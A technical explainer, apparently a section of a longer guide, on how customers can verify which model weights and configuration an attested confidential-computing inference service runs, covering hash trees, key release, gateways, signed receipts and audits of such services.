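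### A small hash tree

A hash tree makes it practical to check every read. The provider splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes those hashes in groups until only one hash, the root, remains.

For example, a file might have four blocks that hold the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 5. A toy hash could turn a block x into 37x + 11 and a pair of hashes a and b into 31a + 17b, keeping only the last three digits each time.

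```
blocks           12      7       30      5
block hashes    455    270      121    196
pair hashes        695             083
root                      956
```

The provider puts the hash 956 in the measured configuration and stores the other hashes on the disk beside the weights. When the serving program reads the third block, the kernel hashes the block's contents, 30, to get 121. It combines 121 with the stored 196 to get 083, then combines the stored 695 with 083 to get 956. This matches the hash in the measured configuration, so the kernel gives the program the block. The kernel can make this check by reading only that block and two stored hashes instead of the whole file.

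If the reseller changes the third block to 33, its hash becomes 232, the pair's hash becomes 524, and the root becomes 453 instead of 956, so the read fails. The reseller can also edit the stored hashes, but has to find values that still produce 956. This takes a few minutes of algebra with this toy function, but nobody knows how to do it with a real hash function.

Tinfoil uses dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that Android phones have used since 2013 to check their system files. Its blocks are 4 KB and its hashes 32 bytes, so each block holds 128 hashes and the tree branches 128 ways instead of two. The tree adds 1/128 + 1/128² + … = 1/127 of the file's size, or about 0.8%, which agrees with the company's measurements. The firm's model would have about 13 million data blocks under four levels of hashes.

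The attestation quote must also cover the root hash. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a way to do this. A configuration file contains the root hash, the kernel's command line contains the hash of that file, and the hardware measures the command line. At boot, measured code checks the configuration file on disk against the hash in the command line. The kernel checks the blocks and returns a read error if one is wrong, so the serving program needs no changes.

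Tinfoil reports that the one-time preparation of the 554 GB of Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks than without. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no further checks and inference runs at full speed. Putting the weights inside the VM image would have given the same proof, but the company preferred to keep one image for all its models.

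### A register that records what was loaded

Both methods above fix the model before the machine boots. An operator that switches models during the day may prefer to have the measured server hash each model it loads and extend a runtime register, such as RTMR3, with the hash.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) sketches a way to tie the evidence to one model when the weights are closed but the server is open source. A digest of the weights can go into a register, into the free bytes of the quote, or into the log of IMA, a Linux feature that records the hashes of files as programs access them. The customer trusts the digest because they have checked the code that computed it.

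This method doesn't prevent the server from loading another model. The customer has to request the quote after loading has finished, check the digest, and refuse the server if the digest is wrong. The customer also needs the list of entries that produced the register's final value, because the value can't be interpreted without it. If the server switches models at noon, the register's value then depends on both digests, and a customer who connects at one o'clock must use the list to work out which model is running.

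Hashing a model's weights is slow, so two research designs avoid repeating it for every request. *KNOX* (2026) hashes the weights once per run and each input-output pair once per call. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* computes one digest at start-up and reuses it in all later evidence.

### A key that only approved code receives

Owners of closed models mostly care about theft. Confidential AI gives the example of a company that has spent millions of dollars on a specialised model and wants to license it to a customer who will run it on the customer's own machines. The company can encrypt the weights and release the key only to an attested machine. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does it roughly like this:

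1. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key server.
2. The machine boots, copies the encrypted weights, and sends the key server a quote that contains a fresh public key.
3. The key server checks the quote.
4. It encrypts the weights key to that public key and sends it back.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a similar arrangement. Changing the drivers, the inference server or any relevant setting changes the measurements, which determine the keys the machine receives. Somebody has to approve the new measurements before the machine can receive production keys again. Confidential AI had to give each workload its own identity, because otherwise any program on an approved machine could have fetched any other program's key. In its system, a workload that starts the right container image with the wrong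 arguments receives the encrypted file but not the key to decrypt it.

Key release protects the model's owner much more than the translation firm, which learns only that someone released a key for some file. If the reseller runs the key server and encrypts Qwen3.6-27B, the machine will decrypt and serve that model. Key release can therefore complement a digest but can't replace it. Tinfoil uses both for private models. The evidence includes the root hash, and only the attested machine receives the disk key.

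| Method | What a customer can conclude | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Digest in the measured configuration | This image loads only these weights | A full hash at every start, and a new measurement for each model |
| Hash tree with a measured root | Every block read from disk belongs to these weights | About 0.8% more storage and 80% longer loading in Tinfoil's tests |
| Digest in a runtime register | Measured code loaded these weights and recorded them | A full hash at each load, and a list that the client must interpret |
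| Key release | Approved code received the key to some file | A key server that has to stay secure and online |

### What the weights digest leaves open

A correct digest identifies a file, but the answer also depends on what the server does with it, so the measured configuration has to fix several other things.

- Quantization can happen during loading. vLLM, a widely used serving engine, can convert 16-bit weights to 8 bits as it reads them, so the file matches its digest while the GPU computes with something else. The launch options need measuring too.
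- Adapters are small sets of extra weights that the server adds to a base model. An adapter can change the answers a great deal and leaves the base model's digest as it was. *Trusted Model Environment* hashes the base model and its adapter together.
- The tokenizer decides which tokens the model receives. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash it separately from the weights.
- The system prompt steers every answer. *Trusted Model Environment* ties a fixed system prompt into each proof of inference.
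- Default sampling settings and the length of text the server accepts also matter. Tinfoil raises the possibility of a provider that shortens the context window when traffic is heavy.
- The serving engine itself, with its exact version and arguments, does the arithmetic and applies all the settings above.
- Any interface that can replace weights while the server runs has to be absent or closed. Some engines have one so that a training system can push new weights into a live server.

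The last item is the easiest to overlook. A digest recorded at start-up stays in the evidence even if someone later overwrites the weights in GPU memory, and dm-verity wouldn't detect the change because it checks only reads from disk. An incident involving weight updates at NEAR AI, another seller of attested inference, is covered with the other audits and breaches below.

### PAL\*M and evidence for each operation

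Chantasantitam and colleagues released PAL\*M, the most thorough design of this kind, in January 2026. It runs in an Intel TDX confidential VM with an NVIDIA H100 in CC mode. For each operation, measured software hashes the inputs, runs the operation, and hashes the outputs. It then requests a quote covering those hashes, the name of the operation and a challenge. Whoever requested the operation can pass the quote on, so a regulator or customer who took no part in the operation can check it later.

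The operations run through most of a model's life. PAL\*M can attest that:

- a processed dataset came from a given original, or has a given distribution of some attribute;
- a model came from given training data, settings and architecture;
- a fine-tuned or quantized model came from a given earlier one;
- a model got a given score on a given test set;
- a model gave a given answer to a given prompt, alone or within a chat session.

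The evidence for a single answer contains the GPU's report and hashes of the prompt, the model, the tokenizer and the answer. It has no separate entry for the temperature, so a customer who cares about sampling has to check that setting in the measured software.

If the reseller openly serves a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, a proof of quantization can link the digest of the 4-bit file to that of the original release, and a proof of inference can link an answer to the 4-bit file. Together, the two proofs let the firm verify that the answer came from a 4-bit version of the original release.

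Training data posed a problem that weights mostly don't. A large dataset stays on an untrusted disk, and the training program reads its records in random order. An ordinary running hash would come out differently for each order. PAL\*M instead multiplies the hashes of the records dᵢ, each hashed together with its index i:

H(D) = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here q is a prime 2,048 bits long. A product is the same in any order, so every complete pass over the data gives the same result. Including the index prevents the host from supplying record 5 when the program requested record 9. The program has to read every record exactly once, and each record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. Weights that fit in memory get an ordinary hash.

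Chantasantitam and colleagues also modelled the protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches a symbolic description of a protocol for attacks. The check confirmed that an attacker who controls the host and the network can't forge or replay evidence, or get a different VM image accepted, without the verifier detecting it. They modelled the VM and its GPU as one unit, so the check doesn't cover what happens if someone reassigns the GPU. It also excludes physical attacks and side channels.

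PAL\*M reports an overhead of under 11% for common operations, compared with the same TDX machine and H100 running without PAL\*M's measurements. This figure therefore excludes the overhead of the TEE itself.

| Operation | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data read from disk | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | up to 2.3% |
| Quantization | 4.8% |
| Evaluation on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | up to 11.2% |
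| Chat session of 50 prompts | 3.8% to 11.4% |
| Single prompt | 46% to 66% |

Two of the common operations slightly exceed the headline figure, and the single prompt far exceeds it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the single prompt took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5, and hashing the model accounted for 27 seconds, nearly all of the difference. The 50-prompt session spent 28 seconds on hashing altogether, so hashing takes about the same time however many prompts follow, and a service that hashes the model at start-up wouldn't need to do it again for each customer. Producing the signed evidence took another 0.7 to 1 second per proof, which is still a long time to add to a short answer. Signed receipts, discussed with gateways and routers, remove the need to request new hardware evidence for every reply.

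### From a hash to known code

The firm still has to decide whether a41f is a good measurement. Imamura writes that for closed software, a customer can confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" and must trust the developer for everything else.

A reproducible build solves this for open-source code. The provider publishes the source and build instructions, and anyone who rebuilds the image should get the measurement a41f. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every step has to be reproducible, which usually includes compiling the program, building the container image, and packaging that image into a form the TEE can boot. Where that fails, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or using an image that a third party has built and checked. Imamura uses an attestable build instead, where a TEE compiles the code and its quote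 links a hash of the source to the measurement of the result. This works even if the source is secret and the build output varies slightly each time, but the customer has to trust that TEE's hardware and the build tools inside it.

Even with a reproducible build, a provider could make an image for one customer from source code that nobody else has seen. A transparency log makes such an image visible. At Tinfoil, an automated workflow on GitHub builds each release from a public configuration file, signs the expected measurements and enters them in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The client software compares the running machine with the logged values before it sends any data. An image for one customer would either fail this comparison or leave a permanent public entry.

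The log doesn't show that a release is good or that it contains the model the customer wants. A client that accepts any release the provider has logged will also accept one with different weights. The log makes the change public, but the firm may not notice until it has been buying translations from another model for a month. The firm would do better to store the root hash it expects and refuse any release with a different one.

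For open weights, the firm can compute that hash itself. It downloads the exact revision of Qwen3.8-27B from Hugging Face, where developers publish models, runs Tinfoil's open-source packaging tool on it, and compares the root hashes. The revision and the numbered packing scheme both have to match, according to Tinfoil's customer instructions, because the hash depends on them. The firm has to do this only once per release, or it can rely on someone else who has done it.

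### The same digest in an audit and in a live service

Nobody outside the company can recompute the digest of closed weights. The company can still publish it, because a hash of billions of unpredictable numbers reveals nothing useful about them. If the digest in the evidence stays the same from day to day, customers know they are still getting the same model, which many users of closed services already want to know.

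An outside evaluation makes the digest more informative and lets auditors check that the running model is the one they tested. If the digest in the evaluator's report matches the live service's digest, the weights are the same, and no outsider has had to see them.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which the developer encrypts the weights to a TEE and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions to the same TEE, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, the program and the questions to the score. A transparency log publishes the record. Later, the TEE that serves the model downloads the record, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and aborts if the hash doesn't match the one in the record. Each answer comes with evidence that links the model,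 its score, the prompt and the response.

The prototype was slow because it used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have only CPUs. A 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model at 16 bits on an unprotected GPU produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12. Most of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled the cost.

The design also lets a developer have a quantized copy audited and serve the original, with a signed record showing that one came from the other. Schnabl and colleagues consider the audit of the copy a valid approximation, but in their own results the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit model 58.9%. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. The record can't prove that the two models behave alike, so for a safety test the evaluator should insist on the version that customers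 will use.

Imamura extends the idea to any automated audit and warns that a developer can run twenty audits and publish only the three that went well. Customers should therefore state in advance which test and settings they require. His prototype checks a Python script for security flaws, and he has only sketched how to apply the method to model weights.

In a June 2026 post, Tinfoil describes a collaboration with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on evaluating frontier models inside TEEs. The auditor provides the test, the laboratory provides the weights and the software to run them, and only the results leave the TEE.

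A shared weights digest doesn't cover the system prompt, adapters or sampling settings. A model that refused dangerous requests in the audit might answer them under a different system prompt, so the evaluator should also report the digest of the full configuration.

### What services publish about the model

Few services offer customers a digest of the weights.

| Service | What outsiders can check | Weights digest |
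|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | A reproducible VM image, a public configuration file, and measurements in a public log | Yes, in the configuration file |
| Cohere | Firmware, kernel, root file system, container policy and GPU firmware, with signed policies in a public log | None listed |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Serving images in a public log, with source and build process only partly public | None in *OpenPcc*'s account |
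| OpenAI's Private Inference | No technical evidence in the news report on the test | None mentioned |

According to *OpenPcc*, outsiders can inspect the software images that Apple runs but can't rebuild them from source. The paper found no public binaries or source code for Google's Private AI Compute.

凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI service that combines confidential computing with verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs. OpenAI began testing it with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. The report doesn't mention a way to find out which weights are running. Phala and NEAR AI also advertise TEEs, but a service can keep customers' data private regardless of which model answers.

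Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the image, model or configuration changes the measurements. But the same page's list of what attestation proves includes the firmware, kernel, inference workload, container policy and GPU firmware, and doesn't mention the model's weights. Cohere's field-by-field guide for customers doesn't contain a weights digest either, and Cohere's *Security Model* doesn't include the weights among the trusted components.

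The statement could still be true. If Cohere stores the weights in the root file system or in one of the approved container images, the existing measurements cover them. If the machine downloads the weights after boot and nothing compares them with a measured digest, a valid attestation is no evidence of which model is running. Cohere describes its code as open source and reproducibly built, so an outsider should be able to check how the weights are loaded, although Kerner reported in September 2026 that publishing the full serving software was still a plan. A customer who needs proof of the model should ask Cohere which measured value changes when the weights change, and how to compute that value from the weights.

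## Following the request through gateways, routers and load balancers

The firm's program has so far talked directly to the machine that runs the model. Many customers never do. Suppose the reseller owns no servers and buys its answers elsewhere:

1. The firm's program sends the contract clause to the reseller.
2. The reseller adds a glossary of legal terms and forwards the request to an aggregator, a company that offers many providers' models at a single address.
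3. The aggregator picks one of the providers that list Qwen3.8-27B.
4. That provider's gateway checks the account and fills in default settings.
5. A load balancer hands the request to the least busy of the provider's four GPU servers.

Server A runs Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits inside a TEE, and its measured configuration determines which weights it loads. Server B runs a 4-bit copy without a TEE because the provider added the server in a hurry when traffic grew.

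### A valid quote from the wrong server

The firm asks for evidence before sending the clause. Its nonce passes down the chain to server A, which returns a genuine quote with the right measurements and weights digest. When the firm sends the clause a minute later, server A is busy, so the load balancer routes it to server B. The French text that comes back looks much as it would have from A. This happens without any forgery or any fault in the load balancer.

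In the refused request described earlier, the firm caught a substituted key by comparing it with the key in the quote. It can't use that check on its TLS connection here, because the connection ends at the reseller, whose key will never match the one in server A's quote, even if the reseller is honest. If the firm requires a match, it will refuse every request, but without the check it learns only that server A exists.

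On a service without any of the remedies below, each party on the path has these powers:

| Hop | What it can read | What it can change | Where it can redirect the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The whole conversation | Prompt, model name, settings, answer | Any aggregator, provider or model |
| Aggregator | The whole conversation, with the glossary | Prompt, model name, settings, answer | Another provider, or a fallback model |
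| Provider's gateway | The whole conversation | Prompt, model name, settings, answer | Another group of servers, perhaps with other weights |
| Load balancer | Everything if it decrypts the traffic, otherwise sizes and timing | Everything if it decrypts the traffic, otherwise nothing without detection | Any server in the group |
| GPU server | Everything it processes | Weights, settings, answer | An outside service, if its software allows that |

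Substitution behind an attested gateway has already happened. *Is private inference real yet?*, a website that tests attested services every day, reports that on 5 May 2026 a client program asked NEAR AI for DeepSeek-V3.1, but the service had silently replaced it with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The client detected this by comparing the name of the model on offer with the name it requested, a check that fails if the substitute is offered under the requested name. The substitution need not have been fraud, because a provider that retires a model and points the old name at a replacement would produce the same result.

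### Choosing an account and choosing a model

The firm has named the model it wants, and the aggregator is brokering the request by deciding which provider and which account will receive it. If the firm had asked for whichever model is best at legal French, the aggregator would have chosen the model, which is called model routing.

Evidence about one of these decisions doesn't cover the other. The aggregator might prove that it delivered the firm's request unaltered to a certain provider, but the provider could still run a different model. Or the aggregator might prove that Qwen3.8-27B was the correct choice under its own rules, then send the request to a provider that serves something else under that name.

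When a provider times out, the aggregator falls back to another provider, sometimes with a different model. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, point out that the gateway making these decisions also writes the records used to explain them and calculate the bill. Its operator can therefore hide a fallback to a cheaper model and charge for the expensive one.

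### Encrypting the request to the model server's key

The firm can encrypt the clause with the public key in server A's quote, without changing the TLS connections. The reseller, the aggregator and the gateway then forward ciphertext. If the load balancer sends it to server B, server B can't decrypt it.

*OpenPcc* works this way, as does Cohere's service. Its gateway stores the model servers' attestation tokens for a few minutes and gives one to the client, which checks it and encrypts the request to the attested key. Only routing information, such as the name of the target server, stays readable. In the prototype, obtaining a new token took about 2 seconds, and checking one took the client 1.5 milliseconds.

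Somebody has to pick the server before the client encrypts the request. If server A then fails, the client must fetch another token and encrypt it again for a different server. The four servers could share a private key to avoid this, but then the firm would need evidence of how each server obtained the key.

Encryption also prevents the companies in the middle from providing most of what they sell. The reseller can't add its glossary, and the aggregator can't read the question to choose a model. These companies may not want to offer encryption, so a firm that insists on it may have to buy directly from the provider.

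The documentation for teep, an open-source program that checks attested services from the customer's own machine, describes two ways to connect to NEAR AI. With direct access, the client ties its TLS connection to the TEE that runs the model. With NEAR AI Cloud, the connection ends at an attested gateway, and the customer needs further proof of what is behind it.

### Signing the answer with the same key

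A model server can also sign what it returns. Phala's *Secure, Privacy & Verifiable LLMs with GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter!* (2025) describes servers that create a signing key inside the TEE and include the public key in the attestation report. After each answer, the server signs the hashes of the request and the answer together, and the customer can fetch the signature by the request's ID. The source code of BitRouter, another tool for checking such services, describes a signature from NEAR AI that also covers the model's name.

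Server B has no key from an approved quote, so its translation would arrive without a valid signature. The firm would discover the switch, but only after server B had read the contract.

The reseller's glossary causes a different problem because it changes the request's hash. Server A signs the hash of the request it received, but the firm can compute only the hash of the request it sent. The firm can't tell from the mismatch whether somebody added a glossary or an instruction to keep translations short.

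The server's software writes the model's name that appears in a signature. That name identifies the weights only if the measured software has checked them against a digest, as described in the previous section.

### Sticky sessions to attested GPUs

A provider can also make its load balancer remember which machine it attested. Prem does this in four steps:

1. The client sends a nonce and the name of the model it wants. Prem's router randomly picks one of the GPU backends that serve this model and forwards the challenge.
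2. The backend returns a report for every GPU it uses.
3. The router creates a session ID for that backend, valid for five minutes and for one request, and sends it to the client with the reports.
4. The client checks the reports and sends its request with the session ID. The router looks up the ID, forwards the request to the same backend and deletes the session.

(Prem calls this component a model router, although the client has already named the model.)

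The session ID prevents a request from accidentally going to a different server from the one that attested. It doesn't by itself prove that the GPUs the client verified processed its data, although Prem calls it "cryptographic proof" of this. The router looks the ID up in its own table, and a dishonest router could then send the request anywhere. For proof, the client also has to check the router's code, or encrypt the request with a public key whose private key only the attested machine holds. Prem's CPU report includes such a public key.

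### An enclave that carries the request

Most large providers of closed models don't offer a TEE to encrypt to, so an intermediary has to hold the customer's request in plain text and forward it to the provider. AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues presented in June 2026, moves that job into an enclave on Amazon's Nitro platform. The operator's ordinary host still handles logins, billing and the choice of account.

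A request passes through AEGIS as follows:

1. A helper program on the client's machine sends a nonce. The enclave returns a quote that contains the nonce and a hash of its TLS certificate.
2. The helper compares the measurement with one that the client has rebuilt from published source code. It sends no part of the request until every check has passed.
3. The enclave asks the host which account to use. The host replies with the names of a provider and a policy, and with the account's credential.
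4. The enclave finds the address in a list inside its own measured image and forwards the request body byte for byte.
5. It returns the answer unchanged. The host receives only token counts, status and timing.

The order of steps 2 and 4 distinguishes AEGIS from gateways that rely on the client to verify a signature afterwards. This order also helps with streamed answers, because a coding assistant may run a command from the first lines of an answer before a signature over the whole answer can arrive.

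The AEGIS code that handles plain text is 851 lines long. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, while the closest open-source alternative, which also transforms requests inside its enclave, has 10,434. AEGIS is short enough that a customer might read it or have a coding assistant do so. To test how well coding assistants find flaws, Xie and colleagues planted ten. Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight. One of the two that Codex missed let the host control which model the request named, which is about the worst flaw the translation firm could face.

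The researchers then tried four kinds of attack: altering commands and making keyword-triggered changes (both described earlier), replacing a software package with a harmful one of a similar name, and copying passwords and keys out of the traffic. All four worked against an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them.

AEGIS added a small delay to short requests, with a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. For a 4 MB request, such as one with images, the total delay rose to 183 milliseconds. The host can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of an answer, and Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can partly reconstruct text from these.

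AEGIS proves that the request was forwarded unaltered, but not which model answered it. Its analysis assumes that the provider and the model are honest, and the untrusted host still chooses the account. The host can't change the model's name in the request, because the enclave forwards the body unaltered, but nothing checks what the provider does with that name. One of the three services in the tests was OpenRouter, which itself chooses a provider for each request. The firm could have proof that its clause reached OpenRouter in a request that still named "Qwen3.8-27B", but no evidence about any later hop. Xie and colleagues suggest that the enclave could require attestation from the next hop when that hop is also a TEE, but the prototype doesn't do this yet.

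### Proving that the gateway followed the rules

AEGIS keeps decisions out of the enclave. When a gateway makes decisions inside one, the operator loads the list of providers, prices and fallback rules after start-up, because these change more often than the gateway's code. The measurement therefore shows which program is running but not which rules it applied to the firm's request.

Wang and Tian's remedy is a contract that the client sends with the request. It lists:

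- the permitted routes, each with a provider, a model name, an account and an address;
- the routes that the gateway may try first;
- the failures that permit a move from one route to another;
- the maximum number of attempts;
- the price list.

The attested gateway compares this with the operator's own policy and keeps only the routes and fallbacks that both allow. The firm might accept provider P, with provider Q only as a reserve after a temporary failure. Following an example in the paper, the client would then judge the record of attempts like this:

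| What the gateway did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| P answered | Accept |
| P timed out, then Q answered | Accept |
| Q answered, and the gateway never tried P | Reject |
| P failed permanently, then Q answered | Reject |
| P timed out, then Q answered from an address outside the contract | Reject |

A simple list of permitted providers would have accepted the first four cases, because they involve only P and Q. The gateway may not switch routes once any part of an answer has reached the client, so no answer combines text from two models. At the end, it signs a record of all attempts, the charge and a hash of the answer. In controlled tests, the added delay was about 0.44 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. A prototype on Nitro also completed 30 live requests, but each had only one route, so they didn't test fallback.

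The provider is outside this protection too. The record proves that the gateway asked P for Qwen3.8-27B and received this answer.

If the firm leaves the choice of model to the aggregator, it may want proof that the aggregator followed its published method and didn't just pick the cheapest model. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to provide that proof without a TEE. The router has a private index of sample questions, each labelled with a suitable model. It finds the samples most similar to a new request, and the models on those samples' labels are eligible to answer.

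The router first publishes a commitment to the index, which fixes the contents without revealing them, and an independent auditor inspects and endorses the index. For each request, the router then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the client that the search over the committed index made the chosen model eligible, without revealing the index. A second proof shows that any text the router added came from an approved collection. Finally, the provider signs the request it received and the answer it gave.

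Let R be the client's request, R′ the version that reached the model, M the model and Y the answer. The client learns that there is some R′ for which all of this holds:

M is eligible for R ∧ R′ is a permitted rewrite of R ∧ Y = M(R′)

The client doesn't learn R′. The first two conditions rest on mathematics and on the auditor's judgement of the index. The condition Y = M(R′) rests on the provider's signature, so a provider that ran the 4-bit copy and signed the result would pass. Yao and colleagues assume that providers are honest and don't collude with the router.

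Proving the choice of model takes 21.9 seconds on average, and proving the rewriting takes 4.2 seconds. The user waited only 4.08 seconds longer per turn, presumably because the router can compute most of the proof while the model is answering. If a conversation stays with the model chosen at its first turn, the average extra wait falls to 0.11 seconds, which may be acceptable in a chat. The router still reads every prompt, so it would see the firm's contract.

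### Receipts over several hops

None of this solves the glossary problem, where an honest change makes the request hashes differ. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), published in March, handles it by having every party that changes something sign a record of the change. It adds a signed field to the model service's ordinary response and doesn't need a TEE.

The field contains a hash of the request as the client sent it and a hash of the answer. The client chooses whether the request hash covers the whole request, all but certain fields, or only certain fields. If the client lists fields, the hash also records which of them were absent, so a company in the middle can't insert a temperature setting that the firm deliberately left out.

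When the reseller adds its glossary, it signs a receipt that links the hash of the old request to the hash of the new one. If the aggregator changes the request again, it adds another receipt that starts from the reseller's hash. Companies that edit or repackage the answer can do the same on the way back. The firm can check that the receipts connect, and decides whose signatures it accepts. Each receipt names the company and carries a label for its policy, but doesn't show the new text.

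Streamed answers arrive in many small pieces, so AEX chains their hashes. The starting value h₀ depends on the request, and for each piece i the server computes

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, hash of piece i and its number)

The final signature covers the last value. If somebody removes, alters or reorders a piece, the client calculates a different last value, and if somebody cuts the answer short, the final signature is missing.

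Guan says that AEX doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt. If server B answers the firm's request and the provider signs for it, every check succeeds. The firm does get a statement that the provider can't later deny having signed, which is useful in a dispute but doesn't help the firm find out what actually ran. Guan tested AEX with a simulated provider on one computer, where verification took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, so its overhead in a real service is unknown.

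Phala combines receipts with an attested gateway. According to Phala's *Receipts and Sessions*, the gateway records six events for each response: receiving the request, selecting a route, forwarding the request, verifying the provider, receiving the answer and returning it. This receipt holds hashes instead of text, and the gateway signs it with a key from its own attestation.

The gateway checks the provider's TEE before forwarding a prompt, and sends the prompt only over a connection tied to the verified key. In Phala's *Attested Routing*, a customer can also restrict a request to one attested channel. If that channel is no longer available, the request fails instead of going through another. Channel IDs change whenever the gateway verifies the provider again, so customers who restrict requests this way must expect some to fail.

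That page says customers have to request this protection, and those who don't may get an unattested provider. Phala's newer documentation says the company now requires a verified TEE for every model at its main address, so customers who forget to request the protection should still get it.

According to Phala's *Verify a Response*, the client must still check the gateway's quote, confirm the signature on the receipt, and compare the recorded hashes with the exact bytes it sent and received. It must then fetch and check the evidence about the provider that the receipt refers to. Without this last step, the line "verified" in the receipt is only the gateway's statement. Ordinary client software does none of these checks, so the customer needs Phala's library or a local proxy.

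How much a provider's verification proves also depends on what the gateway requires. *Is private inference real yet?* found in May 2026 that NEAR AI's gateway checked each model server's evidence but had no list of approved software to compare it with. Any TDX machine with current firmware would have passed, whatever software it was running.

Phala labels each claim about a provider as asserted, refuted or unknown, and its *TCB and Claims* distinguishes claims that hardware proves from those that a provider merely publishes. Phala writes that the origin and quantization of the weights are "not generally proven" and that customers should treat "unknown" as unproven. Some providers also run many models behind one verified gateway of their own. According to Phala's *Provider Verification*, the evidence then covers that gateway, and the receipt records the name of the model. The customer still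 has to find a way to verify which model behind the gateway answered the request.

A receipt from the model server could fill that gap. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard format in which one signature covers the model's identity, the hashes of the input and output, and details of the attestation. Each receipt in the draft covers one inference, and a verifier still has to check the attestation it refers to. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* already produces a comparable record that includes the weights digest, but only for a single server without gateways.

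Here is what a customer can prove with each of the designs for the middle of the path, if the customer performs all the checks:

| Claim | AEGIS | AEX | Phala's gateway | Wang and Tian's contracts | VeriRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway's operator can't read the prompt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No hidden change to request or answer | Yes, as far as the provider | Only if the signers are honest | Partly: hashes show that the gateway changed something | Yes, as far as the provider | Only approved additions, if the provider is honest |
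| The request went to a permitted provider | Yes, from a fixed list | Only by the signers' word | Yes | Yes, with every fallback | Only by the provider's signature |
| The choice of model followed agreed rules | No | No | No | Yes, from the client's list | Yes |
| An attested TEE answered | No | No | Yes, but sometimes only the provider's gateway | No | No |
| The exact weights | No | No | Not in general | No | No |

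### Evidence for the whole path

To cover every hop, the firm would need a set of connected records, roughly like these (with invented hashes):

```
firm         request 51ac, nonce 9920
reseller     51ac -> 8e20, added glossary        signed with attested key
aggregator   8e20 unchanged, sent to provider P  signed with attested key
server A     request 8e20, nonce 9920,
             weights 77d1, settings 0b6e,
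             answer c904                         signed with key in A's quote
aggregator   c904 unchanged                      signed with attested key
reseller     c904 unchanged                      signed with attested key
```

The hashes have to link each line to the next, and c904 has to match the answer the firm received. The firm compares 77d1 with the digest it computed from the published weights, and 0b6e with the settings it agreed to. If the load balancer had picked server B, nobody could have produced server A's line. The provider's gateway and load balancer have no lines because they carry only ciphertext between the aggregator and server A.

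Receipts come too late to keep the contract secret, so each attested party also has to check the next one before forwarding anything, and refuse if the check fails. The firm can rely on those checks only if it knows which measurements each party accepts, so the list of accepted measurements has to be part of the measured configuration or of a contract like Wang and Tian's. The firm also has to review the software of the reseller, the aggregator and the model server, or have someone else review it, and repeat the review when any of that software changes. If the aggregator chooses the model, the records also need to include proof of that choice.

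None of the designs in the table produces this full set. With a closed model, the main obstacle is the provider. Phala's documentation gives the example of a request for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that requires an attested provider, which always fails because none is available. Even if the gateways work correctly, the evidence then stops at the edge of the provider's network. With an open model such as Qwen3.8-27B, the firm can add the glossary on its own computer and encrypt the request directly to a server whose quote covers the weights, which is easier than attesting five hops.

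## What audits and breaches of attested services have shown

A customer who encrypts directly to an attested server no longer has to trust the companies in between, but still depends on how carefully the server was built. In 2026, a professional audit, three break-ins and a series of volunteer reviews exposed faults in services that offer attestation. The signed evidence was usually genuine. Most of the faults threatened the secrecy of prompts, but they also matter to the translation firm, because an attacker who can run code inside a TEE can also change the weights or the answer.

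### An audit of WhatsApp before launch

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them. But AI features such as message summaries need a server to read the messages, so Meta built a system that decrypts them only inside AMD SEV-SNP confidential VMs with protected NVIDIA GPUs. The security company Trail of Bits audited this system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, as it describes in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026).

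One flaw was that the VM loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. These files set environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, and some of these variables can make Linux load extra code into a program. An insider at Meta could have used one to add code that copied every message to another server, and clients would still have seen the correct measurement. Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in these variables and rejects the ones it knows to be dangerous. The files are still not measured, so the fix works only if Meta's rules block every harmful value. Measuring the files would be stricter, but clients would then have to approve a new measurement after every configuration change.

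The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor gives a VM at start-up to describe the machine's devices. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to any part of memory, and the VM's operating system would have opened its protected memory to that device. Meta wrote a boot loader that verifies signatures on the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

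The other two faults that Trail of Bits explains were in how the client checked the evidence:

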